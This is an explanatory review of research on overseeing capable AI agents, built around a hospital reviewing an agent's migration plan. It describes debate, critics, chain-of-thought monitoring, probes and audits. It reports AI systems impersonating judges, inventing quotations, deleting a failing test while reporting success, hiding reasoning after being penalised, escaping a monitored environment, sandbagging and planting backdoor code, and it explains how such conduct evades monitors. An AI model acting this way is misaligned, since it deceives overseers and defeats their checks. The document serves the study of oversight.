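The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B depended partly on the wording of the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last column covers only cases where the judge's verdict was right.

In the three successful pairings, the critic mainly helped the judge reject wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. If 2% of the hospital's plans are harmful and each harmful plan costs 10,000, catching another ten percentage points of them would save an average of 20 per plan.

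Elasky and colleagues found that pairings succeeded only when the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In both failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked less when there was a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them.

In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, as Leike's argument that evaluation is easier than generation would predict. Even so, the critic helped in only three.

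This rule is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairings also used the most capable models.

In the successful pairings, the judges' accuracy ended up within three points of their critics'. That is a good result if the critic is honest, and nobody had trained these critics to win. A hospital unsure of its critic's aims would need the reviewer to catch the critic's false claims as well as benefit from its true ones.

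Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A reviewer with limited time may therefore do better with one independent critique than with a long debate.

### People and AI systems as judges

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people under five conditions. The questions were about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. For example, one pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the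 technology wasn't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements over three rounds. The copy defending the false statement told the judge, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

The main comparison involved 172 of the participants. Among the 92 who read a debate and then answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

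The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the groups were small enough that the difference between their final scores could be chance. How people changed their minds is stronger evidence. After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. After a consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

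An earlier and larger study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. People judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate. Among judges with mainstream views on the subject, 22.9% switched from a correct judgment to an incorrect one after consultancy, compared with 8.6% after debate.

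Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges, with much less consistent results.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B are clearly larger than chance would explain. The AI judges had probably learned many of the answers in training, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy, and the debater arguing for the false answer could lead them to abandon a correct one.

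The researchers told half of the AI judges to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, so that they would start from ignorance. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro by seven to ten points but had little effect on three other commercial models. When told to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debates and 8% afterwards. Its low scores might reflect following instructions more than resistance to argument, since judges were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the argument was good enough.

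Voting helped a little more with human judges. Among groups of three people who had read the same debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, and weighting each vote by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate didn't help. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority usually gave way to the majority, whether or not the majority was right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven AI judges drawn from different models and given different personas, so a hospital that wants its AI judges to confer should at least vary their models and personas.

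A cooperative format might suit weak judges better than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step. The cooperative procedure beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but did about 3% worse for stronger ones. The researchers suggest that strong judges can extract useful information from opposing arguments, while weak judges find it easier to check an agreement. The comparison used only one pair of debating models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The cooperative procedure also doesn't protect the judge if the two systems agree on something false.

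### Arguments built to exploit a bias

The debaters in these experiments argued their side but had no instructions to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested debaters with such instructions. The study used 68 generated debates about four detective stories, in which one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side tried to exploit a known bias by padding its argument, using technical-sounding jargon, relying on a logical fallacy, or repeatedly returning to the facts it had presented first. Neither side could invent evidence. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect.

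The researchers gave the techniques to the truthful and the untruthful side equally often, so judges would have chosen the manipulating side about half the time if the techniques had no effect. They chose it in 59% of the 297 manipulated trials, and in 62% of the 196 trials in which the judge also left a written explanation that the researchers coded. The estimated shift was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The experiment was too small to show that any one technique works by itself.

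The researchers also kept only the manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. The result therefore shows what selected manipulations can do, not how often ordinary debaters would use them. But training debaters to win would also select for whatever sways the judge.

Only 30% of the judges could say afterwards which side had used a biased argument. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time. Judges who were familiar with the technique were no less likely to be swayed by it.

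Attention to the right evidence seemed to help more. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears at a party, and the thief's pointed heels have left marks in the carpet. The colonel, who is innocent, has a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence such as the heel marks to explain their decision, 29 named the right suspect. Only 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons did, and many of those 16 had noticed the pockets.

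Even in debates without any manipulation, people identified the culprit in only 37 of 72 trials, hardly better than chance. The task was hard by design, since the innocent suspect in each story was the one earlier readers had most often blamed. Still, the speaking order influenced the verdict more than the truth did. People were right 75% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and about 32% when it spoke second. A hospital could hold each debate twice, with the order reversed and a different reviewer the second time, and investigate any claim on which the verdict changed.

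### Training with a critic

The original proposal was to train AI systems by debate, but most of the experiments so far used models that had already been trained. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate against copies of itself and found that judges became more accurate, which earlier training of this kind had not achieved. The debaters could again see a text that the judge could not.

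In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions. Nothing was hidden from the judge, and it did not change during training. In the debates, the model being trained also played a critic and wrote one critique before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, r, and the critic's reward was 1 − r.

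Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge, used authoritative language, and declared some problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver didn't develop the same tricks. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. A solver rewarded according to the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers consider this gain of about two percentage points less important than the fact that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who lack the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know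 when to stop training.

These benefits depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training, by default, probably teaches debaters to exploit the judge.

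The critic's instructions had little influence on what it learned. One version told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, but its reward depended on the solver losing, so it learned to attack correct solutions too, often by quibbling over the wording of the problem. Rewards could also override bad instructions. At first, a solver told to give wrong answers sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but training brought it to about the same peak accuracy as before. This is weak evidence about a dishonest agent, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than an aim the model has learned.

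When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic learned to invent quotations and claim that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with a single critique.

In another test, the researchers trained the critic using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. A critic may therefore correctly identify a harmful migration step and still fail to persuade the reviewer.

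Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics in 2026. In that experiment, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. The solver had already mastered most of the problems before training, so Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, more capable models and the word limits.

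In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution without changing the model, then studied what would happen if each side used whichever of several samples the judge rated highest. The method needs about 52,500 model calls for one problem with rebuttals, and they used only 28 problems.

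On programming tasks, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone lowered accuracy even as the solver won more often. Adding a critic prevented the drop, but choosing the most effective critiques gave no measurable benefit over using ordinary ones. Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming tasks and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

### What fits together and what doesn't

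The critic–judge advantage that Elasky and colleagues describe accounts for much of this variation. Debaters who have read a hidden story know more than the judge, and a certified quote lets the judge check what they say. People who knew little about supersonic aircraft had more to gain from a debate than AI judges who already knew most of the answers. But the concept fits these experiments only loosely, because one debater had to defend a false answer and could use the same superior knowledge to do it.

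The results on rebuttals may also be compatible. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment had not learned to bluff, so a rebuttal had less to correct. In the training experiment with a weakened judge, the critic bluffed constantly and the rebuttal was useful. This difference doesn't explain why rebuttals did harm on formal proofs.

Some of the disagreement about whether debate works arises because people use it for different purposes. A developer may want a better solver, and the solver in Wells and colleagues' experiment improved even as the judge got worse. For this, the judge's verdicts only have to favour correct solutions often enough for the solver to learn from them. But the hospital's reviewer needs a correct verdict on one plan, and a critic who can get any plan rejected is useless for that.

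It is still unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic did as well as an optimised one. In Google DeepMind's preliminary experiments, using a critic that didn't learn along with the solver worked no better than using none, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the two together is essential. Selecting among a few dozen samples applies much less optimisation pressure than full training, so a better critic might help only when the pressure is stronger, as Arcadia Alignment suggests. Nobody has tested this by running both methods on the same problems.

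Studies with human judges differ on whether confidence indicates accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. The detective stories in that experiment had a deliberately tempting wrong answer, which may explain the difference. If so, a reviewer's confidence is least informative when somebody has designed the plan to look good.

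### Answers are not plans

Nearly all of these tasks have a known solution, because researchers need one to score the judge. For example, a program passes or fails its tests, and a detective story has a culprit. A migration plan has no known solution to compare it against. The reviewer can check the critic's claim that two records were created on the same day, but has nothing to look up when the critic objects that nurses will probably misread a new screen.

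Errors were also common in the experiments, with half of the answers wrong in many of the debates, so judges had good reason to expect a flaw. If only 2% of plans are harmful, a critic rewarded for every rejection will still object to every plan, so the reviewer will mostly hear objections to good plans and may learn to ignore the critic.

None of these experiments tested the recursive splitting that the formal protocols rely on. The judges read a whole debate of a few short turns, then gave a verdict on the original question. Arcadia Alignment lists protocols that reward recursive splitting among its next steps.

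Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on the relevant kind of task before relying on it. The hospital could plant faults in some of the plans from finished migrations and compare how many faults the reviewer catches with and without the critic. It would also have to include plans without planted faults, to see how often the critic leads the reviewer to reject good work. The test would cover only faults that the hospital's staff could think of, and a more capable agent may make others.

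## Reading the agent's reasoning and internal computations

A critic can help the reviewer find faults in a finished plan, but the agent may have already mentioned those faults in its reasoning. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to convert a set of software tests and deleted one because it was failing. The agent noted the deletion in its chain of thought but listed the conversion as complete in its summary for the user. Zhang studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them.

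If the hospital's agent left something similar out of its plan, a reviewer might find it in a minute by reading the agent's reasoning, while 40 close checks would probably miss it. But the reasoning can be far too long for a person to read, as METR's investigators found, so another AI system would often have to read it. Developers who punish an agent for what they read may also teach it to stop writing such things down.

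### Why agents write down their reasons

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that models need written reasoning for hard tasks. Most language models are transformers, which process each piece of text by passing numbers upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the last therefore has to pass through the written text. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and some have announced bad intentions with remarks like "Let's sabotage".

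Written reasoning gives an overseer much more assurance when the agent needs to write it to do the task than when the agent writes it only out of habit. Arranging 400 migration steps in a workable order probably takes a lot of written reasoning, so the overseer can expect to find the considerations behind the order. Deciding to erase the old servers a day too early takes almost none, so the agent could write at length about the order without mentioning that decision. Korbak and colleagues therefore don't treat innocent-looking reasoning as strong evidence of safety when the model had no need to write.

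Reading the reasoning is still useful in practice. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that an AI monitor was far better at catching reward hacking when it read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Any reader can understand "Let's hack" in an agent's reasoning, even one who might struggle to find a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of how much a monitor can learn this way. Some add a hint to a problem and ask whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and ask which steps the model took, or ask whether the model cheated on a task where the researchers can tell. The monitor's score is

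g-mean² = (share of real cases it catches) × (share of other cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 20% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in nearly every test than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match the ability of a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slightly lower ability a "monitorability tax". A hospital with a few weeks to plan its migration could easily accept both.

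Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped. The researchers showed the monitor the model's new reasoning, which revealed more than its replies did. A reviewer could ask such questions only about steps that look doubtful, so this would add little work.

### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A model can reach an answer for one reason and write down another. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave models hints and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned them. The models often failed to mention a hint that had changed their answer.

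OpenAI saw the same problem in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted the model's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that seemed unrelated to that opinion. An agent could similarly order its steps to finish sooner but write that the order is safer. The reviewer would then check a safety argument that had not influenced the choice.

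A monitor's average success rate can hide how much it depends on honest reasoning. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reported on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) studied a collection of reward hacks, about 77% of which could be detected from the agent's actions alone. On the other 23%, the monitor became unreliable when the researchers rewrote the reasoning to sound well-meant without changing the actions.

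Suppose a monitor catches 98% of the hacks that are visible in the agent's actions and 60% of those that aren't, or 89% overall. If innocent-sounding reasoning lowers the 60% to 10%, the monitor will miss nine in ten of the less visible hacks, but its overall rate will still be 78%. A hospital that looked only at the overall rate would think the monitor had become slightly worse.

### How training can spoil the evidence

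The Decoder reported that when OpenAI's researchers penalised a model for thoughts such as "Let's hack", it quickly learned to hide its intentions and kept misbehaving.

Developers can also weaken the evidence without meaning to. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding shorter reasoning may lead a model to skip steps that a monitor needs to see. Rewarding answers that look good can also change the reasoning, because the same parts of the model produce both. Developers who use a monitor only to find and fix flawed training tasks may still end up, after many training runs, with models whose cheating the monitor misses. Some newer designs would let a model do long calculations without writing anything down.

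Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can distort reasoning that nobody grades. Suppose breaking a rule raises an agent's reward by 1, and a monitor catches one violation in ten and imposes a penalty of 5. Breaking the rule then gains the agent 0.5 on average. If the agent breaks the rule after concluding that "the rule doesn't really apply here", training reinforces that reasoning along with the action. A reviewer would then find a plausible argument that the step is allowed, even if the agent never intended to mislead anyone. OpenAI noticed something similar in Astra, which often described its workarounds on impossible coding tasks as ordinary reorganisation of the code.

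### The decline in 2026

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. No model succeeded more than 15.4% of the time. OpenAI considered this good news, since a model that can't follow a harmless instruction about its reasoning may also be unable to disguise its reasoning.

Astra, however, followed such instructions 60.9% of the time in reasoning of similar length, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. It also wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing, which accounts for most of the decline in what monitors could learn from its reasoning.

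*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the tasks Astra completes half the time without written reasoning would probably take a human 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. If a model can do a task without written reasoning, the overseer has to rely on the model's habit of writing its reasoning down anyway.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found the same trend in models from more than one company. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one test, a monitor saw only a model's actions while the model tried to leave a restricted environment. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped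 the weakest environment without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

OpenAI expects the decline to continue. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the decline to several ordinary ways of improving models. Better text prediction and some design changes can let models do more without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. In December 2025, OpenAI had found no material harm from reinforcement learning in the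 two training runs it examined. But Astra's control over its reasoning rose especially during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating why. The company told Axios that it had not intended Astra to write out less of its reasoning (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to publish such measurements and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI published Astra's results and released the model anyway, largely because Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. Part of the evidence for this comes from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, in which a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for its predecessor. But the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the reasoning, so a model that wrote less incriminating reasoning would get fewer flags even if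 it behaved no better. Other tests don't have this problem because OpenAI could see directly whether Astra attacked a forbidden target.

Monitoring still catches a lot of misbehavior. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so a harmful plan that takes long thought would probably leave traces. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems secretly, a sensitive monitor that saw both actions and reasoning caught nearly every attempt. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that the agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and system logs. He recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted and protecting the systems that record it. For the hospital, this means storing the logs where the agent can't alter them.

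### Training agents to write checkable solutions

Instead of relying on reasoning that an agent happens to write, developers can train it to produce solutions that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with a game that repeats three kinds of training:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
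2. A larger model, the helpful prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A sneaky prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and these become new examples for the verifier.

During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the hospital would still need some reason to believe that its agent resembled the helpful prover.

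Training for checkability gives up some accuracy compared with training only for correct answers, but it can be worthwhile. Using the hospital's earlier figures, suppose 2% of one agent's plans are harmful and the reviewer catches half of those. A second agent writes clearer plans, and although 3% of them are harmful, the reviewer catches 80% of those. Approving the first agent's plans after a check is worth −16.8 on average, while approving the second agent's is worth 22.3.

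Kirchner and colleagues trained the verifier on school mathematics problems with known answers, which migration plans lack.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) applies a similar idea to the reasoning itself. It distinguishes reasoning that omits the relevant facts, reasoning that includes them in a form readers can't understand, and clear reasoning that a monitor misjudges. The researchers trained models directly to be easier to monitor, and this worked in several settings, including on models that had become hard to monitor. It isn't clear how well the gains would survive further training or an agent that adapts to avoid the monitor. The method puts training pressure on the reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues warned could make it less faithful, but faithfulness improved in these experiments.

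### Probes, features and tracing

A model's computations take place in long lists of numbers called activations. Its developers can record these at every layer, whatever the model writes, and researchers have several ways of reading them.

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one kind of information. To build one, researchers collect cases in which they know whether some statement is true, record the activations x in each case, and find weights w and a constant b so that

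score = w · x + b

is high when the statement is true and low when it is false. They can then compute the score for new cases at almost no cost. The hospital might want a probe for whether the agent expects a step to lose data. But the builders need examples with known answers, so the probe could learn what people would believe instead of what the agent has worked out, the same problem that Christiano and colleagues found with the reporter for the diamond vault.

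Probes can pick up things that a reader of the reasoning misses. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* presents nine tasks, many of which involve predicting what a model will do next or detecting what influenced it. On cases unlike the training examples, probes often did better than language models that read the reasoning. Simple methods based on word frequencies often did better too, which suggests that the language models were also missing clues in the text.

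A probe finds only what its builders thought to look for. To get a broader view, researchers train a second network to rebuild each list of activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few patterns at a time:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, or feature, and each f is the strength of that feature. In any given case, most of the strengths are zero. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature and guess what it represents. They can test the guess by strengthening or suppressing the feature and seeing how the model's output changes.

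Researchers use tracing to build an account of how a model's features led to its answer. They estimate how much each active feature contributes to later ones, keep the strongest connections, and test the resulting diagram by suppressing some of the features. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer instead described the school method of carrying the one.

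For a migration plan, a trace could in principle show whether the agent's stated reason for a step influenced its choice, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a plan of 400 steps. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (2026) and concluded that simple probes were coming into use in some commercial systems, but that more advanced methods were not mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them.

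### Searching for a hidden objective

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, and not to reveal this objective. For example, the model had learned that these systems give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

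Four teams then looked for whatever was wrong with the model. Three could study its internal computations and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

This is the best evidence that deeper access helps, though it comes from only four teams. The experiment can't show how much of the success was due to access to the model's internals, because a team could also search the training data and find invented articles describing the scoring errors. A company auditing its own model can search its training data too, but the data might not include an article describing an objective that arose by accident. A hospital that rents an agent would probably be in the fourth team's position.

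Commercial models may also recognise when they are being audited. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025, its researchers found internal features that seemed to represent a situation being artificial. Suppressing some of these features made the model misbehave somewhat more often, so its good behaviour in tests had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. This check required access to the model's internals.

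Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had three days to examine a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence either way. It expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they recognise a test (Apollo Research, 2026).

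A model that hides its abilities can also be hard to identify. In December 2025 UK AISI published an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The auditors could not reliably distinguish sandbagging models from honest ones. Brief training on correct examples brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some honest models, which made them look as if they had been sandbagging.

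### A model that answers questions about another model

Audits like these take skilled people days or weeks. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train an AI assistant that answers questions about another model.

The assistant would learn from a very large number of experiments on that model. Each experiment is a short program that changes something about the model, such as its instructions, training or activations, and measures the result. The assistant practises predicting some of the program's outputs from the others. Running the program gives the correct answer, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. Further training would reward the assistant for solving harder problems with checkable answers, and teach it to turn questions in ordinary language into programs.

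Steinhardt gives the example of finding out when a model sandbags. The assistant writes a program that generates 20 tasks of some kind, runs the model on each task with and without a label calling the task a safety evaluation, and has another AI system rate the answers from 0 to 10. If the labelled answers score more than 1.5 points lower on average, the program reports sandbagging. The assistant must find a kind of task for which this happens. A person can then run the program and look at the results without trusting the assistant.

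The proposal makes good use of the difference between finding an example and checking one, but the person should rerun the program on new tasks. Suppose the label makes no difference, but individual ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. A gap of more than 1.5 points would then arise by chance in about 0.9% of cases, so an assistant that searched 1,000 kinds of task would find about nine false examples. If the person retested all nine, there would be less than a 10% chance that any passed.

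A report that the assistant found no sandbagging is much harder to validate. It could mean that there is none, that the assistant searched badly, or that the model recognises evaluations from some clue other than the label. The program also has to measure what the question was about, and readers of a formal proof face the same difficulty. It is easy to design an experiment to test whether the agent describes this step differently to a technician and to a reviewer, but harder to design one to test whether the agent wants a safe migration. Steinhardt's claim that every well-defined question about a model can be turned into an experiment is still a hypothesis.

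### What full access cannot settle

With today's tools, the hospital can't rule out a hidden objective, even if an auditor has access to everything, including the reasoning, the activations and the training data. Better tools may not be enough. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, that whoever trains certain kinds of model can give them hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection would reveal, even if the inspector can read every number in the model.

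The proof covers behaviour that someone plants deliberately, and it doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces behaviour that is equally well hidden. But an auditor who finds nothing hasn't proved that nothing is there. In a personal note on *Loss of Oversight*, Jordan Taylor adds that problems a model isn't aware of are usually much harder to catch. One example is a harmful response to a rare trigger that is unconnected to anything else the model does.

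Behaviour that waits for a future trigger can affect the migration only if the agent is still making decisions when the trigger comes. A hospital is therefore less exposed if it refuses steps like "write a fix and run it", which leave decisions to the agent during the migration.

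## What happens as the capability gap widens

The hospital's reviewer will probably be about as capable next year as they are now, but the agent may be much more capable. The hospital could spend more on checking, use better AI systems to help, or refuse to use agents above a certain level of capability.

### Which gaps a larger budget can close

Money helps most with a gap in computation. Suppose the hospital has a program that takes one second to simulate any combination of migration steps and report whether they interact badly. One computer could test all 79,800 pairs in 22 hours. Testing the 10.6 million combinations of three steps would take it four months, but 1,000 rented computers could finish in about three hours. The same 1,000 computers would need 12 days for combinations of four steps and more than two and a half years for combinations of five, so a larger budget extends the search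 a long way but never to every combination.

A gap in knowledge is different because the reviewer can't work out what an undocumented abbreviation in the old system means, however much computing power they use. A person or agent who knows has to tell them, and the reviewer needs a reason to believe that source. Running a thousand more copies of the agent would add almost nothing, but the reviewer could pay for a second source, such as an hour with the retired technician who built the system.

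Sometimes the reviewer lacks the concepts to understand an honest answer. If the agent says that a step is safe because of a database property the reviewer has never heard of, the reviewer has to learn about that property before they can use the answer. Taking a 200-hour course to learn it might be worthwhile if the reviewer will use the knowledge on dozens of plans, but not if next year's agent relies on different ideas. In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", Christiano and colleagues raised a related worry that teaching people what a model knows may take far more resources than training the model did.

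METR's investigators encountered this difference after the Hugging Face attack. They had plenty of computing power for their AI readers but too little time to read and understand the results.

### Turning a gap into a probability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an agent that tries to get past it. They rate the players with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players. The difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

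chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((agent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 100 points behind wins 36% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as an agent, and both differ from its general ability. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then proposed that a model's rating in a game depends on its general ability g as follows:

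- if g is below some level g₁, the rating stays at a minimum;
- between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the rating rises by α points for each point of g;
- above g₂, the rating stays at a maximum.

One test used a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and the first to reach 21 wins. The weakest models played badly, and play improved steadily with capability until models found the perfect strategy, which is to reach 1, 6, 11 and 16 on the way to 21. Greater capability doesn't help after that. An overseer can therefore catch up with a far more capable agent in a game like this, but few real plans are so simple.

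In the middle range, the slope α matters as much as the gap in general ability. Suppose overseers gain 0.8 rating points for each point of general ability and agents gain 0.2, and both have the same rating when their general ability is 1,000. An overseer at 1,200 then has a 56% chance of beating an agent at 1,600. If the slopes are swapped, the overseer's chance is only 7%.

### Four oversight games

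Engels and colleagues measured these slopes in four games:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent, who eliminates a player each night. By day, everyone discusses who it might be and votes to eliminate a suspect. The villagers are the overseers.
- **Debate.** The overseer is the judge of a three-round debate.
- **Backdoor Code.** The agent hides a fault in a working program. The program must still pass its original tests but give a wrong answer to an input that the agent chooses. The overseer inspects the code for anything suspicious.
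- **Wargames.** An AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it. Another model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped.

In Mafia, both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better while more capable agents gained almost nothing. Agents gained more than overseers only in Backdoor Code. There, more capable agents were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one.

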